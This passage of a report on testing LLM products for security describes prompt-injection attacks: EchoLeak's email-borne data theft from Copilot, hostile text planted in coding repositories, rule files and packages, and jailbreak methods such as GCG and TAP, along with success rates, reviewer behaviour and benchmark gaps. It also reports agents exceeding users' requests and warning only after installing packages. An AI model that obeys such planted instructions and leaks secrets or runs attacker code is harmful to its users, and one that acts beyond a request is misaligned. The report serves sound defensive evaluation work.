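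### EchoLeak as a test of the idea

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions from an organisation's emails and files. In January 2025 the security firm Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw in it, later named EchoLeak, and Microsoft finished patching it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks the attack into its components. An outsider sends an email containing instructions. Without the victim clicking on anything, Copilot retrieves the email, follows the instructions, finds data elsewhere in the organisation and encodes it in a web request that the attacker can observe.

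Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers.

BeyondMachines' *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot AI called EchoLeak enabled data exfiltration* points out that the attacker could also raise the chance of retrieval by sending several emails on subjects employees ask about, such as staff onboarding. A test with one planted email would not measure this effect.

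A standard target modelled on PoisonedRAG wouldn't have revealed EchoLeak, because it has no confidential documents and its judge checks only the answer. The data-theft level of LLMail-Inject comes much closer, because the attacker's email has to extract a profit forecast from another email. But the data has to leave through the email tool. A product without such a tool would pass that test and could still leak the forecast through a link or an image in its answer.

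To catch this kind of flaw, a target needs confidential documents next to the hostile one, a display that renders links and images as a real product would, and a log of all outgoing requests. The target's designers could have known this before 2025, because *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in the same product. In that flaw, found in February 2024, a phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide the results in a link. The user had to click the link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about LLM security, called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

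Even so, a public target could only have shown Microsoft that models will put confidential data into a web address. Microsoft's own code determined whether Copilot's interface would then send the request, so the company would have had to run the same test on Copilot. Such a flaw can also be fixed outside the model. Amazon dealt with a similar one in its assistant Amazon Q by no longer displaying links, which reduces the third factor to zero for that route, however often the model follows the attacker's instructions.

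The log has to cover the provider's servers as well as the user's computer. In the ShadowLeak attack, a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send inbox data to an attacker's address. The agent made the request from OpenAI's servers, so monitoring on the victim's machine could not have detected it.

### Settings to fix and settings to vary

A standard version needs one base configuration that every tester can reproduce, plus a few declared variations. The table lists the settings that changed results in these studies or would have hidden EchoLeak.

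| Setting | Fixed in the base version | Variations to report separately |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | A dated copy, with the number of relevant passages for each question | More passages that contain the correct answer |
| Splitting and search | Passage length, embedding model, similarity measure, type of index, reranker | Other passage lengths; no reranker |
| Passages in the prompt | One value of *k* | Smaller and larger values |
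| Planted text | Number of texts, their length, and whether they contain the question | No copy of the question; normal document length |
| Questions | Exact wording, and what the attacker knows of it | Rephrased questions that the attacker hasn't seen |
| Ways out | Access rights, tools, treatment of links and images, logging | Each way out on its own |

The type of index is easy to overlook. Large systems often use an approximate index, which finds good matches without comparing the question with every passage, whereas an experiment may use exact search. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026) questions whether exact search is still suitable for testing attacks on large knowledge bases. It also offers a simple measure of the first factor, which is the share of questions with at least one planted text in the top *k*. It calculates this share separately for the questions the attacker used to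 write the texts and for new questions.

Testers should publish all three factors along with the ASR, so that readers can tell whether a low ASR comes from the search, the model or the filters. They should also report benign utility and the share of legitimate documents that the filters remove.

If each of the six settings had three possible values, testing every combination would take 3^6 = 729 versions. Changing one setting at a time takes only 13, but it misses effects that appear when two settings change together. In RAG Security Bench, the number of passages in the prompt (*k*) made little difference to most attacks on the original documents. But with a medium number of added correct passages, the CorruptRAG attacks became more effective as *k* rose. Those two settings should therefore also be varied together, which adds four versions for a total of 17.

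## The coding agent as a standard target

A retrieval-augmented assistant mostly answers questions, so holding its documents and search constant controls most of what affects the test results. A coding agent, such as Claude Code, Codex or GitHub Copilot, also runs programs on a developer's computer, so its attack success rate (ASR) depends heavily on what it may do without asking and how carefully anyone reads its permission requests.

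### From the request to the finished change

Suppose a developer downloads an open-source project and asks the agent to make a failing test pass. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle that follows. The product assembles the model's input from its own instructions, the project's files, the session so far and the descriptions of available tools. The model proposes an action, such as opening the test file. The product checks that the action is allowed, carries it out and adds the result to the next round's input. Over many rounds, the agent reads the test, plans a fix, installs a missing package, edits the code and runs the test again. It may also call outside tools, such as an issue tracker.

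Coding agents offer several permission schemes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval prompts before each command or file change, a sandbox that isolates the agent's tools, and an option to skip all prompts. In auto mode, a classifier reviews each action in the user's place.

Readers can infer little from a product's name about which of these protections are on. Zhu, Huang and colleagues looked for ten security mechanisms in 40 coding products. Of the 400 combinations, they confirmed that the mechanism was present in 205 and absent in 83, but couldn't determine the other 112. About half of the confirmed mechanisms are off until the user turns them on.

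### Where hostile text enters, and what it can do

| Injection surface | Who might write there | How the agent meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Repository text, such as code comments, tests and README files | The project's owner or a contributor | It opens the file to do its task |
| Issues and pull requests | Often anyone with an account | It reads a bug report |
| Rule and skill files | The project, or a stranger who shares a file | The product loads them as instructions |
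| Package metadata and setup files | A package's publisher, or whoever edits the setup instructions | It installs what the project needs |
| Command output | The author of any program it runs | It reads a log or an error message |
| Tool descriptions | The supplier of an outside tool | The product adds them to the model's input |

The agent might leak secrets, such as access keys or private source code. It might write insecure code that stays in the project after the session ends, or run an unwanted command that deletes files. Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM Agents* adds the sabotage of verifiers, the checks meant to show whether the agent's work is correct.

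Coding agents resist attacks through some surfaces more reliably than others. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, asked nine combinations of product and model to set up small Python projects. When an error message included an instruction to install an unfamiliar package, all nine refused in every run. When a project's own requirements file pointed to an untrusted package source, only one of the nine avoided it every time. A target that tested only error messages would miss the failures of the other eight.

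### Differences from an office assistant

AgentDojo's simulated bank has 11 tools, each with a narrow purpose. A coding agent's main tool is the command line, which can do almost anything the user's account can. One of AgentDojo's best defences made the agent choose its tools before it read outside data. This would protect a coding agent much less, because the command line it uses to run tests can also send files to an attacker.

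An attack on a coding agent can succeed even without persuading the model of anything. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted code that sends a secret to an outside server. In one set of runs, where the agent's task was to run a project's tests, the theft succeeded 44.7% of the time. The agent opened the poisoned file in 72.3% of these runs, and the theft succeeded in 51.3% of those, or about 37% of the whole set. In the remaining successes, the agent ran the code without reading it. Strictly speaking, that is not prompt injection, and training the model to ignore hostile instructions would not have prevented it.

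Sessions are also long, so harm can come many steps after the agent reads the hostile text. This is the main objection to testing coding agents with threat snapshots, which score a single call to the model. Session length also affects tests that run the whole session. On one project, a normal request led to 52 tool calls and six test commands, one of which set off the planted code. A terse request led to 37 calls and two test commands, and the agent never reached the planted code. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues conclude that the agent was no more alert in the second case but did less. A tester who stops every session after 40 calls could lower the ASR in the same way.

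Coding agents' warnings often come too late. In Bagmar and Saraf's tests of misspelt package names, agents tried to install the attacker's package in 91 runs and flagged the problem afterwards in 68 of them. Installing a Python package can run its author's code immediately, so Bagmar and Saraf count these runs as failures. A judge that read only the agent's closing message might count them as successes.

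### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Your AI, My Shell* (2025) reports an early large test, with 314 attacks hidden in rule files. Cursor's ASR ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% across five programming scenarios. In one scenario, 89% of the attacks made Cursor run a command, and 83.4% of those runs counted as successful. Taken literally, this means about 74% of all the attacks succeeded. A later summary, *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026), gives an overall range of 41% to 84% for Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are no longer current.

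In a newer test, the ASR depended heavily on what the developer asked the agent to do. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues ran Codex 1,920 times with GPT-5.4 in 20 poisoned repositories. The ASR was 45.5% when the task was to run the tests, 24.9% for setting up the project, 14.8% for adding a feature and 8.6% for fixing a bug. An agent that is fixing a bug inspects code more selectively and is less likely to execute the poisoned file. Adding security rules to the agent's instructions made it warn the user more often but didn't clearly reduce the ASR.

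| Study | Products and models | Cases | Success check | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Your AI, My Shell* | Cursor, automatic choice of model | 314 attacks in each of five scenarios | The commands that the agent ran | 66.9% to 84.1% |
| Zhu, Zhao and colleagues | Codex with GPT-5.4 | 1,920 runs | A mock server receives the planted secret | 8.6% to 45.5%, depending on the task |
| Zhu, Huang and colleagues | Six products, all with GLM-5.2 | 23 tasks, 2,500 runs | The state of the system after the run | 0.8% to 95.6%, depending on the security settings |
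| Bagmar and Saraf | Nine pairs from four products and seven models | 12 scenarios, 10 or 30 runs each per pair | The packages installed, and whether a warning came first | 0% to 100%, depending on the scenario and pair |
| Dziemian and colleagues, coding scenarios | 13 models | 15 scenarios | A program and usually an LLM judge | 2.5% of attempts |

The last figure is low partly because it counts every failed attempt by every contestant. The coding scenarios also had a lower ASR than the competition's other scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that their prewritten conversations, taken from real coding sessions, may resemble the data used in the models' safety training.

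Other evidence points the opposite way. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted all 140 handwritten injections when they operated a web browser. As coding agents that loaded malicious skill files, the same models had average ASRs of 33.3% and 66.8%. The gap can't be attributed to coding alone, because the attacks also differed and agents are supposed to follow skill files. It is still a good reason not to use browser results to estimate a coding agent's ASR.

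Few of these tests report utility alongside ASR. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports both for 30 standard injection cases. Codex with GPT-5.4 had an ASR of 23.3% and completed 70.0% of the users' tasks. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an ASR of 16.7% but completed only 36.7% of the tasks. The difference in ASR is two cases out of 30 and could easily be chance, while the difference in utility is ten cases.

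The security company Snyk publishes a vendor's evaluation that treats the coding agent as one of four archetypes, alongside a chatbot, a human resources agent and a personal assistant. Hofer, Fischer and Baader, in *How We Evaluate Model Risk*, explain that each archetype fixes the tools, data and instructions so that only the model changes. An automated attacker revises its injection after each failure, and where possible a program checks the final state. For each attacker goal, the score is

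score = 1000 × min(2.5 × ASR, 1) × impact / 9

where Snyk rates the impact from 0 to 9. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 100 as a coding agent and 152 as a chatbot, with lower scores being better.

Readers can't convert that 100 back into an ASR. For a single goal, it would mean an ASR of 4% at maximum impact but 8% at half that impact. The published score also combines many goals, and for some of them, such as bias, Snyk tests only the chatbot and uses the result for the coding agent too. Snyk plans to add uncertainty estimates, which matter when differences between models are small.

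### One model in several products

Snyk keeps the agent constant, so its ranking shows which model is safer in that agent. The ranking would hold in other products only if the product made little difference or affected all models alike. Testers can check this by running one model in several products.

Bagmar and Saraf tested the same models on identical repositories in Claude Code and Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent. In one attack, the agent was told to install a package from an untrusted source on the developer's machine. Claude Opus 4.8 caught it in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code but only 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI. When the untrusted source was an outside web address, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught it in none of 10 runs in Claude Code and all 10 in Copilot CLI. Each product did better in one of these comparisons, so no fixed correction for the product would convert one set of results into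 the other.

Their explanation is that Claude Code pauses before it runs a command, which gives the model a chance to refuse if something looks suspicious, whereas Copilot CLI's instructions make models more cautious about unfamiliar web addresses. This is plausible, but they compared two whole products, and Copilot CLI ran with automatic approval while Claude Code normally asks the user. Varying only the pause within one product would test this better. Bagmar's contact address is at Microsoft, whose subsidiary GitHub makes Copilot CLI, but the results don't consistently favour that product.

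*CARI* (2026) compares commercial products with a minimal agent. Averaged across attacks, the attack success rate for GPT-5.4-mini fell from 84.7% in the minimal agent to 61.3% in Codex, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5 it fell from 98.0% to 58.7% in Claude Code. Results varied widely between attacks. Collecting the machine's IP address worked every time in every configuration, while adding a fake login key never worked in either product. The attacks whose success rates fell most contained openly suspicious commands, so the products may have reacted to the wording rather than the aim.

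*Trojan Horse* (2026) concludes the opposite, that the outcome depends mainly on the model and the product only adjusts it. The best support comes from a test that didn't use prompt injection. In *Step-Zero Attack*, Qin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a compressed file that expands to far more than its stated size. They tried all 42 combinations of seven products and six models, with automatic approval. In 32 combinations, the agent unpacked the file and exceeded a disk space limit it hadn't been told about. Four of the models did this in all seven products, while the other two did it in only four of their 14 combinations.

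These findings are compatible if the product matters for some attacks and not for others. None of the seven products stopped the four careless models from unpacking the file, but a pause or a warning in the instructions may be enough to stop a suspicious installation. Testers need to try every combination of product and model, as Qin and colleagues did, to find out whether the product matters for a given attack.

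### The person who approves the commands

Changing permission settings can affect the ASR more than changing products does. Zhu, Huang and colleagues kept the model the same and switched one mechanism at a time. Turning on automatic approval raised the ASR from 29.2% to 95.6%. Cutting off the network lowered it from 57.1% to 0.8% but reduced utility by 24.5 percentage points, because legitimate tasks require the network too. Blocking a list of dangerous commands reduced successful attacks and slightly improved utility. The mechanisms can't be ranked by their final rates because the starting rates differ.

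The 29.2% figure describes a setting, not users' judgement. Manually approving every request gives much the same result as automatic approval. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most of those commands are harmless, so Anthropic also tested how people respond to dangerous ones. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a prompt for an obviously dangerous command. The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, so developers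 may be more careful in real work.

Independent studies suggest that the problem is real, though its size is uncertain. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. According to the summary of that study in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a human had explicitly approved most of the actions that exceeded the user's request.

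Users can read a permission prompt carefully and still not know what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

### Three success rates for one model

Suppose a tester hides an instruction to send the project's access keys to an outside server, then runs the same model 100 times under each of three settings. All the numbers are invented except the reviewer's 13.6% rejection rate, which comes from Anthropic's experiment.

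| Setting | Runs in which the model issues the harmful command | Runs in which the keys get out | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval, open network | 30 | 30 | 80% |
| Human approval, open network | 30 | 26 | 80% |
| Automatic approval, sandbox with restricted network | 30 | 1 | 60% |

With human approval, the reviewer rejects 13.6% of the commands, which reduces 30 thefts to about 26. If the command comes early in the session, the reviewer rejects 17% and the attack success rate (ASR) is 25%. After 50 prompts, the ASR is 28.5%. In the sandbox, the model issues the command just as often, but only one theft succeeds, through a server that the sandbox still allows.

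None of the three ASRs measures the model alone. The 1% depends on this sandbox, so it would be badly wrong for a company that doesn't use it. The 30% in the first column comes closest, because the tester can record it before any reviewer or sandbox intervenes. Even that figure is specific to one product, since *CARI* and the tests by Bagmar and Saraf show that the product can change what the model attempts.

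The first column may also differ between settings, because an agent whose command fails can try another way. If it asks the same reviewer twice, and the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one request is approved is 1 − 0.136², or 98%. The ASR with human approval would then be 29%, almost the same as with no reviewer. Testers therefore have to run each setting instead of calculating its ASR from the first column.

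A test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs used real attacks to compare two such settings. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had an ASR of 19.0% with full access and 5.8% when an automated reviewer checked its actions, with 720 attempts per setting. OpenAI, which makes Codex and competes with Anthropic, has since updated the reviewer. The comparison between the two settings is more informative than the comparison with Anthropic's own models, none of which failed in auto mode.

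### Settings to fix and settings to vary

| Setting | Fixed in the base version | Variations to report separately |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | A dated copy, with the location and wording of the hostile text | Each of the other injection surfaces |
| Request | One exact wording of one task, such as running the tests | Setting up the project; fixing a bug |
| Product | Version, system prompt, tools, and rule files | The same model in other products and in a minimal agent |
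| Permissions | Automatic approval, with no lists of allowed or blocked commands | A human or automated reviewer; a sandbox |
| Network access | A local copy of the package registry and a mock server for stolen data | No network |
| Session length | A limit on model calls, and the point at which the agent meets the hostile text | A higher limit; hostile text that appears later |
| Success check | The final state, plus a log of every command, including blocked ones | None |

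Automatic approval is the best base setting because it shows what the agent does when nobody intervenes, and any tester can repeat the test. It is also realistic, since Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Human reviewers are expensive, and their decisions vary. A program could replace them by rejecting a stated share of dangerous commands, and a smaller share later in the session. It would have to recognise those commands, which is easy when the tester planted the attack and knows its goal.

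The base version needs some network access because testers otherwise couldn't tell whether an attack would have sent stolen data out. The local package registry keeps the available versions constant and prevents testers' malicious packages from reaching anyone else.

The limit on model calls should be high enough for the agent to finish nearly all the tasks when nobody attacks it. Testers should also report how many sessions reached the limit, because a session that ends before the agent reads the hostile text does not test whether the agent resists it.

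## Attack catalogues: risk lists, taxonomies and ready-made attacks

A tester who uses a standard target still has to choose her attacks, and many teams start from a published catalogue. "Catalogue" can mean any of four kinds of publication, and only two of them, probe libraries and test sets, contain attacks she can run.

| Kind | Examples | What it standardises | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
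| Ranked risk list | OWASP's two Top 10 lists | Names of risks and their priority | The attacks, the target and the rule for success |
| Taxonomy | MITRE ATLAS, NIST AI 100-2 | Definitions, and how attacks relate to each other | The same, and which attacks matter most |
| Probe library | garak, PyRIT, Promptfoo | Code that sends attacks and judges the replies | The target, the choice of attacks and often the judge |
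| Frozen test set | HarmBench, JailbreakBench | The harmful requests and usually the judge | The target, and how to turn a request into an attack |

### OWASP's ranked lists

OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order:

1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
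3. Excessive agency
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

Excessive agency means an application has more tools, permissions or freedom to act than it needs. Unbounded consumption means usage that runs up costs or makes the service unavailable.

The entries are of different kinds. Prompt injection is a method of attack, information disclosure is a result, and improper output handling is a fault in the surrounding code. EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, arguably involved all three, so a team that counts findings by entry could report it three times.

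OWASP based earlier editions on practitioners' judgement alone. For this one, it compared their vote with 7,714 recorded incidents, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify, co-founder Steve Wilson told the security company ReversingLabs. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, and unbounded consumption rose from tenth to sixth.

Prompt injection ranks first in OWASP's top ten, but it would have missed the list on incident numbers alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP argues that companies work hard to prevent injection, so few successful attacks reach a public database. That may be right, but the same argument could justify a high ranking for any risk that experts fear but that has few recorded incidents. Public databases can't show whether the argument is correct, because they don't record attacks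 that a company stopped quietly or never noticed. The ranking is therefore a judgement about priorities and a poor guide to how often such attacks succeed.

In December 2025 OWASP (2025) released a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with input from over 100 contributors. Its announcement highlights "Agent Behavior Hijacking", tool misuse, and the abuse of identities and privileges. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* apparently lists the same hijacking entry under the name "Agent Goal Hijack". An email that makes an agent pay the wrong person counts as prompt injection on the LLM list and as hijacking on the agentic one.

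### MITRE ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy

A taxonomy defines types of attack and organizes them without ranking them. MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base from the American non-profit MITRE, separates an attacker's aims at each stage (tactics) from the methods used to achieve them (techniques). NIST's AI 100-2 classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things.

OWASP (2026) maps its new list to MITRE ATLAS and NIST. The mapping helps a team translate a finding from one vocabulary into another, but it does not provide attacks to run.

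### garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo

NVIDIA's LLM scanner garak has four components (Derczynski et al., *garak*, 2024). A generator connects to the model under test. A probe supplies attack prompts, which an optional "buff" alters. A detector then checks each reply to determine whether the attack worked.

In late 2025, garak had 33 categories of probes, usually with one to five probes each, according to *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025). One category has four probes that differ only in the grammatical tense of the request. Other categories test a model's competence instead of its resistance to jailbreaks, so an average over all 33 has no clear meaning.

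Microsoft's PyRIT is more of a toolkit for building attacks. The tester gives an attacker LLM a goal, and it converses with the target. After each reply, another LLM decides whether the attack has succeeded and whether to continue. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) explains that PyRIT also offers several kinds of scoring, including yes-or-no verdicts and rating scales. Two teams that report PyRIT results may therefore have used different attacks and different judges.

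Promptfoo generates attacks to suit the application, which the tester describes in a configuration file. *Promptfoo vs Garak*, by Promptfoo's co-founder and chief executive, Webster, contrasts this with garak's curated library. Webster isn't neutral, but each approach does have an advantage. Attacks written for a help-desk assistant are more likely to find its particular weaknesses, while a library lets the tester send identical prompts to several products.

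*AI Red-Teaming Design*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, places such tools on a spectrum from convenience to flexibility. The most convenient tools give the tester a ready-made process with fixed assumptions about the attacker. If those assumptions don't fit her product, running the tool correctly won't help.

### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

HarmBench contains 510 harmful requests and JailbreakBench contains 100. Both measure whether a model can be made to comply with such requests, and neither puts hostile text in a document or a tool's output.

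These sets specify the requests but not always the attacks. HarmBench comes with 18 methods for turning a request into an attack. The simplest sends the request unchanged. Among the others, PAIR has an attacker LLM revise its prompt after each reply, and TAP explores a tree of possible prompts and drops the unpromising branches, according to *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026). A model that refuses every unchanged request may comply with the same requests when TAP is used, so a HarmBench score means little unless the tester names the method.

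### Indirect injection in four catalogues

Suppose the team behind the help-desk assistant wants to test it for indirect prompt injection through the supplier's leaflet. Each kind of catalogue either contains something relevant to this test or has a conspicuous gap.

OWASP's definition of prompt injection covers any input, from an attacker or an ordinary user, that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend. This includes both the leaflet and input from an employee who confuses the assistant by accident. The team learns that the risk deserves attention but has to devise its own test.

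MITRE and NIST both distinguish indirect from direct injection, so a team at least knows that an indirect attack must arrive through a document. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) builds another taxonomy from the research literature. It uses "prompt injection" only for instructions that arrive through outside data, and lists 47 subtypes. It splits what OWASP treats as one risk into prompt injection and jailbreaking.

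In the probe libraries, by contrast, the label "prompt injection" can exclude instructions hidden in documents. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) used garak to test reasoning models, and its "prompt injection" category consisted of six probes that try to override the system prompt or other instructions. Garak puts its probes for instructions hidden in documents in a different family, "latent injection". *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) sorted the attacks of four scanners into common groups and classed three scanners' prompt injection attacks as jailbreaks.

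HarmBench and JailbreakBench have no indirect injections at all. InjecAgent and AgentDojo do, but they have different rules for success.

A team could therefore type garak's six probes into the chat window, see them all fail and truthfully report that the assistant passed a prompt injection test, even though nobody had altered the leaflet and the document search might never have run. For "we tested for prompt injection" to be informative, the team also has to state the injection surface, the attacker's goal, the attacks used and what counted as a successful attack.

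### One attack under 29 names

Iyer and colleagues, who work at the security company Palo Alto Networks, wanted to find out how much of the known range of attacks the public benchmarks cover. They first needed a list of known attacks, which they compiled in four steps:

1. They took 932 papers from 2023 to April 2026 out of Promptfoo's database of LLM security research.
2. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted every named attack that works on a model in use, excluding attacks on its training. This produced 6,366 mentions in 863 papers.
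3. They merged spellings and aliases, partly with rules written by hand, which left 2,521 groups of attacks.
4. They assigned each group to a leaf, meaning an end point of their branching taxonomy. About 5% of groups matched a leaf by name, and Gemini classified the other 95%.

The taxonomy has 507 leaves, of which 106 contain no attack from the papers. The researchers added those 106 because attacks of those kinds seemed possible or appeared elsewhere in the security literature. After review, they also discarded 161 of the 2,521 groups as out of scope or not really attacks, so 2,360 is the better count.

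The attack GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) appeared under 29 names across 376 papers. It searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request. Another attack, AutoDAN, had 11 names. A reader who searches for one name will miss results published under the others, and a team that collects attacks from several papers may run the same one twice and count it as two.

The opposite problem is also common. Sixty leaves each contain ten or more distinct techniques, and the largest, for altered images, contains 126. A benchmark could include only one of those 126 and still be described as covering the leaf.

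### How far to trust the model's classification

Two experts reviewed 200 of Gemini's classifications. According to the paper's appendix, one accepted 92% of them and the other 72%, largely because the stricter expert wanted the most specific leaf available in the taxonomy. The paper's main result, 184 correct classifications (92%), therefore depends on the more lenient standard. Most of the 16 errors were in the right branch but on the wrong leaf.

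Agreement was higher on broad categories than on exact ones. Iyer and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 classify the same 200 attacks and also compared the two experts' choices on 115 of them.

| Level | Gemini and Claude agree | The two experts agree |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's aim (4 classes) | 94.5% | Not reported |
| Cell of the matrix (24) | 80.5% | 86.1% |
| Leaf (507) | 63.0% | 70.4% |

Even the experts disagreed on the leaf in three cases out of ten, so some of the difficulty is in the categories themselves.

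Gemini also missed 9 of the 85 attacks in 13 papers that an expert checked by hand, though everything it extracted from them was a genuine attack. The missed attacks were less famous ones, including PoisonedRAG, so new or obscure attacks are probably undercounted.

The choice of papers also limits the taxonomy. Iyer and colleagues checked their collection against an independent survey and found that it contained only eight of the 26 relevant attack papers the survey cited. The taxonomy still covered all the techniques from the other 18, because papers in the collection mentioned them too.

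### The matrix of aims and defences

The audit uses a matrix with four rows and six columns. The rows are the attacker's aims, adapted from STRIDE, an established scheme for classifying threats to software. An attack belongs in the first row if it succeeds when the model outputs harmful text, and in the second if the model has to act, for example by running code.

Each column stands for the defence that the attack gets past:

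- Instruction attacks defeat the model's ability to put the developer's instructions first.
- Persuasion defeats its safety training, for example with a deceptive story.
- Obfuscation hides the request from input filters. GCG's strings belong here.
- Cross-modal attacks use images, audio or video to avoid safeguards made for text.
- Indirect injection exploits the model's failure to separate outside data from instructions.
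- Attacks on model internals manipulate or probe the model's computation.

The numbers in the table are leaves. The letters H, I and A mark cells covered by HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, respectively. An asterisk means partial coverage.

| Attacker's aim | Instruction | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 78 (H*) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H*) | 0 | 13 |
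| Hijacking the system or its tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (I, A) | 0 |
| Stealing information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (I, A) | 13 |
| Disrupting the service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The three benchmarks cover six of the 24 cells, or only four if partial coverage doesn't count. Adding JailbreakBench and two other sets of harmful requests covers no further cells. Iyer and colleagues placed the benchmarks in the matrix by reading their documentation, so Gemini's classification errors hardly affect this result.

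### Zero overlap between benchmarks that share two cells

Iyer and colleagues state that the three benchmarks have "zero overlapping cells", but in their own matrix InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells. The three benchmarks therefore cover six cells in total, instead of the 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 they would cover without overlap.

The claim makes sense only as a comparison between HarmBench and the two agent benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which is how the paper explains it in the next clause. Read that way, it is a useful warning that a model's HarmBench score doesn't directly measure its resistance to hostile documents. But the further claim that no benchmark can cross-check another's area is wrong for InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test the same cells. Running the same agents on both would show how far their results agree.

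One of the shared cells, stealing information through indirect injection, has no leaves in the taxonomy, and Iyer and colleagues describe the combination as absent from the literature. Yet InjecAgent alone has 544 cases of it (32 attacker instructions combined with 17 user requests). The cell is probably empty because each leaf can occupy only one cell and the researchers classified most forms of indirect injection as hijacking, whatever the attacker wanted. This is a weakness in the taxonomy, since an empty cell may reflect how the researchers classified attacks rather than a gap in the literature.

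### What 25% measures

The 25% figure gives every cell equal weight. The six covered cells contain 409 of the 507 leaves, so coverage measured by leaves is about 81%. Iyer and colleagues reject the higher figure because the number of leaves reflects how much researchers have published on a subject, and neglected threats can still be serious. The objection is fair, but equal weights don't reflect risk any better. A company that rents a model through an outside provider can do little about attacks that require access to the model's internals, and might reasonably ignore most of that column.

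The service disruption row is stronger evidence of a gap. In OverThink, a published attack, models used up to 46 times as many tokens (the units of text that providers bill for) and still answered correctly. A judge that reads only the answer would miss the attack. A benchmark has to record tokens, delays and costs to detect it, and none of the six that Iyer and colleagues audited does so.

Public testing probably has fewer gaps than the audit suggests, because the audit covered only six benchmarks. Agent Security Bench, which it omitted, includes a type of attack that alters the user's request to make an agent call a malicious tool. Under the audit's rules, this attack seems to belong in the cell for hijacking through instructions, which the matrix shows as uncovered. Iyer and colleagues also cite BenchOverflow, a 2026 work that measures excessive output, though they treat it as evidence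 for a future benchmark.

### Scanners that misjudge their own attacks

A probe library's results are only as reliable as the detectors that judge the replies. Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu ran garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval against four 2024 models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, with about 5,000 attack prompts. They labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand and compared their labels with the scanners'.

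All four scanners made notable errors. Garak had the highest error rate in recognising successful attacks, at up to 37%. It relied mainly on string matching at that time, whereas PyRIT, the most reliable scanner, used LLMs as judges.

Brokman and colleagues also concluded that garak had the most effective attacks, with success rates from about 20% to nearly 70% depending on the type of attack. But they took those rates from each scanner's own detectors, and garak's detectors were the least accurate, so part of its lead may come from misjudged replies. The tools and models have all changed since, so the ranking is now mainly of historical interest.

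The problem has persisted. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) kept garak's attacks and the models' replies the same and changed only the evaluator. The evaluators disagreed substantially in 22 of 25 attack categories, and the reported scores varied by up to 33% in either direction. Identifying the unreliable categories and re-evaluating them raised accuracy from 72% to 89%. Only the evaluator could have caused the differences, so this test is more controlled than the 2024 comparison. However, it doesn't show which scanner is now best, and no newer comparison of several scanners with hand-labelled replies appears to be public.

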